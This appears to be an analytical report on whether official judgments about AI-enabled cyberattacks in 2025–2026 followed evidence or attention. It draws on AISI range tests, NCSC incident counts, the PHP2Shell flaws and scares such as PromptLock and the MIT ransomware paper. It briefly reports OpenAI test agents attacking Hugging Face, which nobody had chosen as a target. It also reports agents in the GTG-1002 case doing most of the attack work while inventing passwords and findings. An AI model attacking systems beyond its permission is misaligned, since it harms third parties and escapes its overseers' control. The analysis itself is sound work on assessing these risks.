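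British officials were fairly consistent about what attackers were doing. In April, Horne wrote about organisations that had neglected their security. In November, he said AI had not created new ways to attack. The post on agentic frameworks then gave real cases that fitted this view.

The December result is harder to fit into it. AISI said that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute calling this "original and experimental security research". The models had to work out some of the techniques for themselves, although breaking into a Windows network to steal an administrator's credentials is a familiar kind of attack.

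The greater difficulty for the NCSC's message is that AISI's target, Zero Energy, followed many recommended practices. Haigh noted that it might be more secure than many real company networks. For most of the year, officials could tell organisations that AI would mainly expose those that had failed to do the basics. On 24 November the NCSC said that good practice would stop nearly every AI-assisted attack it had seen. A week later, AISI reported that models could defeat Zero Energy. Both statements can be true, because the NCSC was describing attackers with cheap tools and AISI was testing the best available models. But the NCSC's statement is a weaker guide to 2027 if similar models become free to download.

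Haigh kept the advice the same but changed how quickly he wanted organisations to follow it. That was reasonable for the many networks that fall below the standard of Zero Energy. The advice is less useful to an organisation that already meets that standard, apart from the parts on monitoring and recovery, which the test could not assess because the range had no defenders.

Officials changed their minds more clearly about who would benefit from AI. In March the NCSC and AISI hoped to preserve the defenders' advantage, and in July the NCSC warned that the balance could shift. Martin reports that by late November David Chismon, who co-wrote the post on agentic frameworks, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on.

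### The same tests, cited again

These warnings rested on fewer sources of evidence than their number suggests.

| Warning in 2026 | Main evidence | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC and AISI post, March | Tests of multi-step attacks | AISI |
| Ministers' letter, April | Evaluation of Mythos Preview | AISI |
| New Zealand's page on Mythos Preview | Number of flaws found | Anthropic |
| NCSC statement on test incidents, August | Attacks by models during evaluations | Mainly AI developers |
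| Horne's speech and the Annual Review, 3 November | Incident reports and a formal assessment | NCSC, including classified intelligence |
| NCSC post on agentic frameworks, 24 November | Incidents reported by organisations | NCSC |
| NCSC post on Zero Energy, 1 December | Cyber range result | AISI |

Three of the seven depend on AISI's tests. AISI tested different models on increasingly hard ranges, so the December warning added new evidence. But AISI and the NCSC are both part of the British government, and the NCSC helped review the range whose result it then cited, so its warning was not independent confirmation of AISI's finding. The NCSC's role probably did not inflate the result, since the reviewers were trying to make the network harder to break into.

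Outsiders can't tell which judgments in the assessment published with the Annual Review depend on classified intelligence. The ministers' letter and the December post instead cited tests whose methods and results AISI had published, so anyone could at least examine the limits of that evidence.

The 24 November post has the best evidence about attackers because it rests on incidents that organisations reported to the NCSC. The frameworks are also noisy on a network, so investigators can recognise them fairly easily, but quieter uses of AI would be missing from this evidence. The NCSC did not say how many incidents it counted before or after September, so the size of the "marked rise" is unknown outside the agency.

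## Have real attacks changed as much as the judgments?

British incident counts showed no clear surge by the end of August 2026, although models had improved sharply and officials had become more alarmed. The counts don't record whether an attacker used AI, and they end just before the NCSC began seeing attacks run with agentic frameworks. They are good evidence against a very large increase before September 2026, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

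### Four years of NCSC figures

The NCSC counts the reports of attacks it receives, the cases that need its support, and the cases it considers nationally significant. Its reporting year runs from September to August. The figures below for 2023 and 2024 come from the NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024), those for 2025 from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025), and those for 2026 from ITPro.

| Year to August | Reports | Cases needing support | Nationally significant | Of which highly significant |
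|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,005 | 371 | 62 | 4 |
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 | 12 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 18 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | Not stated |

Serious attacks probably did more than double in 2025, since the totals for 2024 and 2025 seem to cover the same kinds of incident. In 2024 the NCSC added together the incidents it graded "significant" and "highly significant". In 2025 it counted its top three categories, but the highest, a national emergency, had no cases. The apparent 61% fall after that is less certain.

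The fall is less certain, because ITPro and techUK both give the figure of 80 without explaining whether the NCSC still used the 2025 definition. If the NCSC had narrowed it, incidents under the old definition could have risen. The count of reports depends least on how the NCSC grades a case, and it rose by only 6% in 2026 and remained below its 2024 level. The NCSC changed how it collected these reports in 2022–23, however, and warned against comparing that year's total with the previous year's 1,226.

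The timing of the 2025 jump does not fit AI as the cause. Anthropic described its first case of an agent running an extortion campaign in August 2025, the last month of the NCSC's reporting year. The NCSC handled fewer cases the following year, even though that year included GTG-1002 and most of the agent-run operations that Anthropic later reported.

A better explanation for part of the jump is that one flaw in a widely used product can cause many incidents, whether or not attackers use AI. CPO Magazine reports that three vulnerabilities, in products from Ivanti, Fortinet and Microsoft, were behind 29 of the incidents the NCSC dealt with in 2025. In 2024, two zero-days led to six nationally significant incidents. But even if all 29 incidents in 2025 were nationally significant, they could account for only a quarter of the increase of 115.

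The NCSC's judgments about AI sometimes went further than its own figures supported. In its 2024 review, it wrote that many states and criminals were already using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, but it received slightly fewer reports that year than the year before. The judgment could still be correct, since attacks might have fallen further without AI.

According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), the 2026 review found that none of the AI use that the NCSC saw in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. Like the finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began by four familiar routes, this covers which methods attackers used, not how often they used them, so they could still have used the old ones more often.

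### What other counts add

The NCSC learns of attacks only from its partners and from victims who report them. The government questions organisations directly for its Cyber Security Breaches Survey, so the survey can pick up unreported attacks. In the 2025/26 survey, 43% of businesses had suffered a breach or attack in the previous year, about the same as before, according to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*. The share hit by ransomware fell from 3% to 1%. The cybersecurity minister, Liz Lloyd, said in response to the results that AI was "making the threat more acute".

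The survey's main figure is a poor measure of how many attacks occur because it counts a business once however often it is attacked. If attackers hit the same firms twice as often, the figure would stay at 43%. The fall in ransomware is encouraging, but at such low percentages a few firms' answers can change the result considerably.

New Zealand's NCSC, which publishes figures every quarter, responded to 1,164 incidents in the first three months of 2026, a very slight increase (*Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents*, 2026). Phishing and the theft of login details were the most common types. Direct financial losses rose by 76% to $5.6 million, of which individuals lost $5.2 million. More convincing AI-written fraud could raise losses without raising the number of incidents, but so could a few unusually large thefts.

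Scotland is the main exception to this picture of little change. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Cyber Activity Report 2026* (2026) records 43 public-sector incidents in 2025 that needed a coordinated response, out of 183 since 2018. The average before 2025 was about 20 a year, so the number roughly doubled. The Scottish Government also warned that organisations under-report attacks. The rise could reflect more attacks, more reporting or a more active coordination team.

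The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited in practice. Each vulnerability gets one entry, whether attackers used it against one company or ten thousand, so the catalogue could grow without any increase in attacks if attackers tried more vulnerabilities. VulnCheck came closer to measuring the effect of AI when it found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 vulnerabilities it had traced to Anthropic.

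AI might also shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attacks that use it. The NCSC judged in May 2025 that this interval had shrunk to days, but it did not publish measurements over time. The interval was already shrinking by January 2024, when attackers were using AI mainly for text and simple code, so AI probably did not start the trend, though it may have continued it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

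In the clearest case of AI-assisted discovery followed by real attacks, researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server without a password.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer identifies the underlying problem, but nobody shows how to exploit it |
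| 30 July 2026 | The security company Calif begins examining PHP with OpenAI's models |
| 11 August | Calif reports the first flaw; OpenAI finds it independently the same day |
| 24 August | Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reports its own discovery |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack on a decoy server |
| 20 October | Details begin to leak |
| 21 October | PHP releases fixes, a day earlier than planned |
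| 24 October | Attackers run commands on three decoy servers |
| 26 October | CISA adds both flaws to its catalogue |

Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol through an OpenAI programme for securing open-source software. Wiz used the same model, its own software and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Clubic's *Ces failles critiques de PHP dormaient depuis des années* (2026) adds that the developer who noticed the problem in 2024 was fixing another bug from a security audit. The maintainers discussed several fixes, but these risked breaking existing software, and the discussions stalled. The PHP Foundation later called this a structural failure. The foundation had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

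This looks like an unusually good measurement of uplift, because people had known about the problem for two years without finding a way to exploit it, and researchers using AI found one in about two weeks. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, Wiz researcher Sagi Tzadik told WIRED that an attacker could not have used the bug, "at least, not a human one". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) raises the argument that the flaws would have been effectively harmless without AI.

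The comparison is weaker than it looks because the maintainers were a small team deciding how to repair their code, and they had not spent two years trying to attack it. Calif and Wiz employ specialists in attacking code. A fair test would have given similar specialists two weeks without AI. Wiz estimated that one researcher had done in a week what would once have taken a large team months, but it was describing its own product and its parent company's model.

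Calif's Ryan Austin was more modest about the role of AI. He said he had used no models or tools that other people couldn't get, according to OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026), and he cautioned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts". I think his account is the most useful for judging uplift. It suggests the models greatly helped a skilled researcher but does not show that a novice could have done the same. It is also somewhat worrying, because a skilled attacker could have had the same help.

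### From leak to attack

The researchers and maintainers kept the flaws secret for about ten weeks while they prepared the fixes, but Amazon saw its first attempted attack four days before the fixes came out. Richter (2026) reports in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* that Amazon did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaw. Calif then published a demonstration video by mistake, which encouraged others to work out the attack.

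Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement. The number reached tens of thousands within 45 minutes after the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions that night. Cloudflare had turned on protection for its customers, including those on its free plan, about nine hours before the announcement.

Far fewer attacks are known to have worked. Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* reported that, as of 23 October, security companies had not confirmed any successful attacks using the PHP2Shell flaw. Amazon had already described the flaw as "broadly exploited". Both accounts can be true if Amazon was counting attempts, but a reader could easily have thought that attackers were taking over many websites.

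The first confirmed successful attacks came on 24 October. Adel Karimi, who leads incident detection at the AI company Perplexity, had set up decoy servers running a vulnerable version of PHP. Attackers using two internet addresses ran commands on three of them, 35 times in all. A second researcher, Marcus Hutchins, confirmed the finding, according to Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*. Karimi had configured the servers to make an attack easier, so his results don't show how often attacks would succeed elsewhere.

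CISA listed the flaws as exploited two days later. Clubic's *PHP2Shell* points out that the listing does not show how many sites attackers compromised. That number is still unknown. The known disruption came mostly from precautions. The UK took 32 government services offline, largely to install the updates, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis shut down its public database of economic statistics.

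It is hard to tell how fast the fixes spread. The internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 34.4 million vulnerable installations on 23 October, two days after the release. But Origo's *Milliónyi weboldalt érinthet a veszély* (2026) cites a VirusTotal estimate of 5.1 million reachable servers using PHP, whether vulnerable or not. The two services must have counted different things, and a count from a single day doesn't give a rate of patching.

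The more lasting problem is that 73% of PHP installations were running versions the project no longer supported. Their owners can't just install the official update. They must move to a newer version or wait for a fix from whoever supplied their software, so some will probably stay vulnerable for years.

The British NCSC sent organisations 110,000 notifications and alerts about the flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This figure measures the agency's efforts to warn owners and doesn't show how many were attacked.

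The first confirmed successful attack came three days after the fixes were released, which is consistent with the "days" the NCSC described in May 2025. The speed of the attacks is therefore little evidence of a change since then. According to the published accounts, AI helped the researchers who found the flaws. The accounts don't show whether it also helped the attackers, who had leaked information and other people's demonstrations to work from.

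### Why more fixes need not mean more attacks

British officials saw the number of flaws software makers were fixing as a sign that AI was changing the threat. Horne said in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. But experts had not observed a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

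This makes sense because most attackers are not limited by a shortage of flaws. They can already use stolen passwords, phishing, and old vulnerabilities that owners never patched. Suppose a gang has enough people to extort ten companies a month and can choose from 500 usable flaws. Doubling the number of flaws would not help it extort more companies, but an AI agent that did half of the gang's work might.

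New flaws matter more to attackers whose targets have blocked the easier ways in. A spy trying to hack into a well-run defence ministry may need a zero-day, and AI could save months of work in finding one. But such attacks are a small part of the total, and victims may not discover them for a long time.

Each fix protects everyone who installs it, but attackers can also use it to learn where to look in systems that don't have it. Whether attacks rise depends largely on how quickly owners install fixes. With PHP, Cloudflare could protect many owners before the announcement. Makers of old industrial equipment can rarely do the same for their customers, which is one reason the NCSC is concerned about infrastructure.

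The number of undiscovered old flaws may eventually fall too. Jake Williams of the security company Hunter Strategy expected researchers to find more long-lived bugs like those in PHP, but told WIRED that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". If he is right, a high number of fixes in 2026 could leave attackers with fewer openings later, at least in software that people keep up to date.

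### Why victims rarely see the AI

An investigator examining a victim's network can see which commands the intruder ran, when, and from what address. None of this shows directly whether a person, an ordinary script or a language model chose the commands. Conclusive evidence is usually on the attacker's computer or in an AI company's records.

A few traces can help investigators identify AI use, such as PROMPTSTEAL's connection to a model, telltale comments in generated code, or the noise of the agentic frameworks. These are easier to spot when the attacker is careless, so identified cases probably overrepresent careless attackers.

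According to ITPro, the security company CrowdStrike reported that a China-linked group, Vapor Panda, had used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days, or about 18 organisations a day. As with GTG-1002, the pace alone is weak evidence of AI use. Investigators would also need to know what the attackers did at each organisation.

An investigator may overlook AI's role in an attack, such as a model writing the phishing email, or overstate it by crediting an agent with the work of a script. The NCSC's finding that AI enabled no new class of attack is similarly limited, because it covers only the AI use that the agency recognised.

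Totals avoid this problem because an extra attack counts whether or not anyone detects the AI behind it. But they reveal only large effects. If AI let a tenth of attackers carry out twice as many attacks, the total would rise by 10%. Reports to the NCSC fell by 12% in 2025 and rose by 6% in 2026, so other changes could easily hide an effect of that size. If half of attackers doubled their output, the total would rise by 50%, which would be much harder to miss.

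The NCSC could narrow the gap by publishing the number of cases in which it found signs of AI and the standard it used to identify them. The count would still be too low, but if the standard stayed the same, counts from different years could be compared.

### How long a lag would be normal?

Harm can lag behind capability because attackers need access to a good enough model, then tools built around it, then time to choose victims and break in. The victims then have to notice the attack. This delay has no standard length, but the cases so far give a rough idea of it.

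Anthropic first reported a criminal using an agent to extort real organisations sixteen months after Fang and colleagues' laboratory tests of April 2024. The delay may be getting shorter. AISI found that open models trail the best ones by four to six months. If that gap holds, criminals could expect something close to the Mythos Preview of April 2026 between August and October. The NCSC first saw attacks with agentic frameworks in September, which fits that estimate, although the agency did not say how capable the models behind them were.

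Publication adds a further delay. An attack in September 2026 falls into the NCSC's reporting year ending in August 2027, and the agency has recently published its annual reviews between October and December, so more than a year could pass before that attack appears in an annual total. The 2026 figures are therefore weak evidence against Horne's warning of an unprecedented rise, which was about the months ahead, but stronger evidence against the idea that the rise had already happened.

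A lag can explain flat figures only for so long. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said AI would transform cyber attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". If the NCSC counts in the same way and again receives about 1,800 reports in the year to August 2027, either defenders will have kept pace or the warnings will have been wrong about the timing. New Zealand's quarterly figures could show a change sooner.

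## Did the revisions follow evidence or attention?

Officials and AI developers became much more worried between 2024 and 2026, while British incident counts showed no clear surge. New test results could explain the change, but so could the attention drawn by headlines, famous product launches and frightening statistics. The two are hard to separate because they often arrive together. For example, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it released new measurements and started a worldwide news story on the same day.

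### What each explanation predicts

A revision driven by evidence should follow a new measurement or a documented case, and the body making the revision should name that evidence. It should also change only the judgments about the stages of an attack that the evidence covers. For example, a model's ability to find more software flaws would justify revising a forecast about initial access but not one about phishing.

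A revision driven by attention should follow headlines, change more in tone than in its probabilities, and repeat claims that nobody had checked.

Timing is the weakest of these signs because a big launch produces both evidence and headlines. The most useful cases are scares that had little evidence behind them and test results that got little notice.

### Eight revisions

| Date | Body | Old judgment | New judgment | Trigger cited | Independent check at the time |
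|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | NCSC | AI helps most with phishing | Finding and exploiting flaws will matter most | None | SQLite's fix for Big Sleep's flaw; Fang and colleagues' tests |
| November 2025 | Google | Productivity gains only | Attackers deploy malware that queries AI | Five malware families | For PromptLock, whose makers had come forward |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | People closely direct the agent | Agent does 80 to 90% of tactical work | GTG-1002 | None published |
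| February 2026 | OpenAI | Below High | Treated as High | Could not rule out High | AISI's trend across models, but no check of the rating |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Opus 4.6 rarely builds exploits | Mythos Preview builds them often enough to restrict access | Its own tests on real software | AISI's tests; maintainers' fixes |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | High | Critical | Its own assessment of GPT-6 Astra | Irregular's tests, which partly agreed |
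| 24 November 2026 | NCSC | Attackers will automate more | "Marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks | Incidents since September | FBI warning about the same tool |
| 1 December 2026 | NCSC | AI mainly exposes neglected networks | AI can break into a hardened test network | AISI's Zero Energy range | None outside government |

Most of these revisions cite a measurement or a case, as we would expect if they followed evidence. The NCSC's May 2025 revision cites neither, but it changed only part of the forecast. The agency made vulnerability research its top concern and left its view of phishing largely unchanged. A body reacting to general excitement about AI would probably have raised every part of the forecast.

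The two revisions of November 2025 seem less well supported by evidence. Google based its revision on a few malware families, and Anthropic based its own on an unpublished calculation. Anthropic's account had some indirect support because, according to CPO Magazine, the NCSC had already described state-backed groups automating stages of an attack after the break-in in its 2025 review. But the NCSC also said in the review that these groups were not yet using AI to innovate in significant ways.

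The "marked rise" of November 2026 had better outside support. According to Martin, the FBI had warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using Artex, the most prominent of the attack frameworks the NCSC named. Attackers had also reportedly used it against the European Commission in October. The FBI's warning supports the claim that such attacks were happening, but it doesn't show how much they had increased in Britain.

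### How good were the NCSC's forecasts?

The next table scores judgments from the NCSC's January 2024 and May 2025 assessments against the public record as of early December 2026.

| Forecast | Made | NCSC's term | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks over two years | 2024 | Almost certain | Serious British incidents rose, then fell, with no clear link to AI | Unresolved |
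| More advanced uses of AI appear before 2025 | 2024 | Unlikely | The best-documented cases began in August 2025 | Right |
| AI gives little or no help with movement through a network | 2024 | Minimal or no uplift | Agents worked inside victims' networks in 2025 | Probably too low |
| Most groups adapt existing models | 2025 | Almost certain | Attackers used commercial and open models | Right |
| Criminals turn AI models and security-testing tools into services | 2025 | Highly likely | Attackers combined testing frameworks with resold access to models | Largely right |
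| Vulnerability research is the most important AI development | 2025 | Highly likely | Models found many flaws, but few known attacks used them | Right on capability, unclear on harm |
| Teams of people and AI are harder to identify and track | 2025 | Highly likely | The known frameworks were noisy and easy to detect | Wrong so far |
| Fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027 | 2025 | Unlikely | No known case by a human attacker | Still open |

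The NCSC was best at forecasting how attackers would get AI. In 2025 it expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on commercial penetration-testing tools, which companies use to test their own security. The attacks it described in November 2026 used software built for such testing. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* adds that Russian hackers had been retraining open models for their intelligence needs instead of building their own. This goes a little further than the forecast, which expected the most capable states to have the resources for more ambitious work.

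The forecast about detection has been the least accurate. The NCSC thought automation would make attackers harder to track unless defenders had effective AI help of their own, but the known frameworks turned out to be noisy. This assessment is provisional, because the NCSC also warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

GTG-1002 doesn't contradict the 2025 judgment on full automation. The NCSC wrote that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop", and Anthropic described people choosing targets and approving the important steps. Someone had to check the agent's work because it invented passwords and findings, so these approvals were more than a formality, even if they lasted only a few minutes.

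OpenAI's test agents are a more serious problem for the forecast. In July 2026 they attacked Hugging Face, although nobody had chosen it as a victim. If the NCSC's sentence covers every attack, whoever or whatever starts it, the forecast arguably failed that month. But the surrounding text is about criminals and states, so the sentence is better read as covering only attacks they start. Zero Energy doesn't settle the question either, because it was a simulation with no defenders.

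Even a clear failure would not show that the forecast was bad, because events that the NCSC calls unlikely should happen about three times in ten. Outsiders would need many resolved forecasts to judge whether the agency's percentages are well chosen. It has published only a few forecasts, and several are too vague to score.

### WormGPT and FraudGPT

In July 2023 the email-security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot its seller advertised to criminals as a ChatGPT without restrictions. It reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. SlashNext had it write an email pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice, and called the result persuasive and cunning. Later that month another security company, Netenrich, reported on FraudGPT. Its seller offered phishing pages, malicious code and hacking tools from $200 a month, and claimed more than 3,000 sales.

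These reports showed that criminals were selling chatbots to one another, but gave little evidence about uplift. A single email without a comparison doesn't show that WormGPT wrote better than a competent fraudster or ChatGPT. The sales figure for FraudGPT came from its seller. WormGPT's makers closed it in August 2023 and blamed the publicity.

The NCSC's assessment six months later was more cautious than the advertisements. The agency judged that AI would help unskilled attackers most with phishing, the one use SlashNext had demonstrated, and much less with malware.

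### PromptLock

On 27 August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced PromptLock as the first known ransomware to use generative AI. Its researchers had found samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. PromptLock sent fixed prompts to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and ran the scripts it returned. The scripts listed the files on a computer, inspected them, copied selected data and encrypted it. According to ESET, a function for destroying data seemed unfinished.

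ESET said immediately that it considered PromptLock a proof of concept and had not seen it used in an attack. TechRadar's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted* also called it a proof of concept, but its headline included the words "why we should all be worried".

Researchers at New York University built PromptLock, which they called Ransomware 3.0. Infosecurity Magazine's *First AI-Powered Ransomware* explains that they uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing and that ESET found it without knowing where it came from. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned of the mistake two days after its announcement. ESET's correction is dated 3 September, a week after the announcement.

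ESET still maintains that PromptLock was the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That is defensible as a description of the code, but no criminal made it and it had no victims. *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, records that the prototype had caused no actual harm. Google's November 2025 list also included PromptLock, labelled experimental, so the prototype became part of a statement about what attackers were doing.

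Other evidence also supported the general worry. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* argued that criminals were already using AI for encryption and extortion. Anthropic's report that August described both the extortion through Claude Code and another criminal who used Claude to develop and distribute several kinds of ransomware.

### The 80% paper

The MIT Sloan case is the clearest example of people repeating a number without checking it. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper dated 10 April, claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors worked at MIT Sloan, the university's business school, and two at the company Safe Security.

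The paper reports 2,811 ransomware attacks and links 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" groups. It lists eight such groups:

815 + 548 + 314 + 189 + 155 + 93 + 84 + 74 = 2,272

The paper counted every attack by these eight groups. If a gang had used a chatbot once to translate a ransom note, all its attacks would count as "AI-driven". The body of the paper more carefully attributes the attacks to groups "utilizing AI", but the executive summary and subtitle make a claim about the attacks themselves.

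Evidence that the groups used AI was also weak. For four of the eight, including the two largest, the cited sources were advisories from the US agency CISA. *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) reports that none of these advisories mentions AI. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the source was a web page whose title says the group was "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period studied. Only the source for FunkSec has a title that describes a group already using AI. FunkSec's 74 attacks were 2.6% of the total, and it may not have used AI in all of them.

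The paper also called WannaCry and NotPetya examples of AI-powered attacks. Both date from 2017 and spread by ordinary programming.

Some trade press articles stated the claim more strongly. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" the 2,272 attacks and that the statistic was based on comprehensive, real-world data. Rosenquist (2025) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* that criminals had adopted AI faster than anyone predicted. Both articles relied on the same paper, so neither independently confirmed the claim.

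In October Kevin Beaumont, who would criticise Anthropic's GTG-1002 report a month later, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and pointed out that it described Emotet, which had been gone for years, as AI-driven. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that MIT Sloan then took the paper down and said the authors were updating it. The school also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

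Michael Siegel defended the paper by saying its main points were that criminals' use of AI was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it". That position is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a paper that gave the share to two decimal places.

The true share of ransomware attacks that use AI is unknown. Beaumont, who follows these gangs closely, said he had never seen an AI ransomware incident. His testimony is useful, but it doesn't show that the share was zero, because investigators seldom see an attacker's prompts. Gooding notes that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the telecoms company Verizon both found AI in phishing and other deception in 2025, but no evidence that it was driving ransomware on the scale MIT Sloan had claimed.

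### An attack blamed on AI within days

On 27 November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and state pensions, announced disruption to some online services, and later confirmed a cyberattack. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, which he cited to argue that people must keep control of AI. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions that the government had identified no particular tools or methods and that his remark was not a forensic finding.

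Burnham may well be right. The NCSC was helping with the investigation and had been seeing other attacks that used AI agents. But nobody outside government could check the claim when he made it, and journalists will probably repeat it whatever the investigators find.

### When judgments came late

Elsewhere, judgments lagged behind the evidence. Fang and colleagues showed in April 2024 that GPT-4 could exploit most of a set of published flaws. Six months later, OpenAI still described its models' help to attackers as "limited, incremental". It didn't rate any model above Low for cyber risk until February 2025.

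The NCSC's judgment on full automation has gone longer without a published update. Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in April 2026, but the published summaries of the NCSC's November assessment included no new probability for automated attacks. The agency may have thought the old one still held because the models in AISI's tests, unlike real attackers, faced no defenders, but it would have helped to say so.

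AISI also underestimated models it was testing itself. It expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, but two did.

These delays fit poorly with the attention explanation, under which bodies would overreact. They don't fit the evidence explanation perfectly either, because a body that followed the evidence closely would have revised its judgment sooner. Publishing schedules probably explain some of the delay, since an agency that issues a formal assessment every 15 to 18 months will fall behind when the tests change every few months.

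### Many warnings, few sources

On 22 June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries issued what Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) calls a rare joint statement about advanced AI. These agencies share intelligence and read the same test results, so their warning does not amount to five independent pieces of evidence.

Much of the other agreement between bodies also rests on shared sources. British ministers and the NCSC both relied on AISI. New Zealand's NCSC repeated Anthropic's count of flaws. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 described an incident that matches Anthropic's account of GTG-1002. A mistake in one of these sources would therefore appear in several official documents that seem to confirm one another.

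If *n* estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, averaging them is worth as much as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Five estimates are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones if the correlation is 0.8, and about 2.8 if it is 0.2. Nobody has measured the correlation between official judgments of AI, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly shared sources reduce the value of agreement.

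The best checks came from people who had their own evidence and could have disagreed, such as the Mozilla and curl developers who judged Anthropic's findings against their own code.

Developers have a commercial interest in both alarm and reassurance. Calling a model dangerous advertises its capability and can help sell it to defenders, while calling the risk small can allow a release with fewer restrictions. Security vendors gain mainly from alarm. Safe Security, for instance, sells an AI-based system for measuring cyber risk, and in a paper with MIT it urged companies to adopt AI for that purpose. Gooding points out that MIT's programme is also a consortium that companies pay to join. These interests are a good reason to check these groups' emphasis and unpublished calculations, but they don't explain well why judgments changed, because OpenAI and Anthropic were selling models in both 2024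 and 2026.

### Which claims followed the evidence?

The best argument that the revisions followed attention comes from the spring of 2026. AISI published its faster estimate in February, but ministers didn't write to businesses until April, eight days after the launch of Mythos Preview, which made news around the world. Their letter also turned AISI's narrow finding into a claim about AI in general. But by then AISI had tested Mythos Preview and found it stronger than any earlier model, so ministers also had new evidence.

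The best argument that the revisions followed evidence rather than attention is that no government judgment in the table of revisions cites WormGPT, PromptLock or the MIT paper, three widely covered scares. Only Google, a company, used PromptLock, and it labelled the program correctly.

Evidence explains the changes in claims about *what models can do* better than attention does. The judgments rose after test results, usually late, and outsiders could examine many of those results. OpenAI's two ratings are less certain than the rest because the company based them on capabilities it could not rule out.

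The evidence for claims about *what attackers do* was weaker in 2025, when it came from a few company reports that outsiders could not check. By November 2026 the NCSC could draw on incidents from several sectors, although it did not publish a count.

The NCSC has hardly changed its claim that *AI is increasing the number of attacks*, so neither explanation fits. The agency was almost certain of an increase in January 2024, before there was much evidence or much news about AI agents. By the end of that year, NCSC (2024) stated the increase as fact without publishing a measurement.

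Attention best explains the changes in tone, especially in press releases. NCSC headlined its 2024 assessment *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*, although it had called that rise only "likely" and was much more confident about attacks in general. In November 2026, NCSC described Britain as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years" in the headline of *Cyber chief* (2026), without giving a probability.

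Probabilities also change as people retell them. According to RUSI's account of Horne's June 2026 lecture, attackers would "likely" use AI at scale against old technology in critical infrastructure by 2028. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes him as saying "highly likely", without "at scale". Anyone comparing June with November could therefore find a rise in official concern or no rise, depending on which account they had read.
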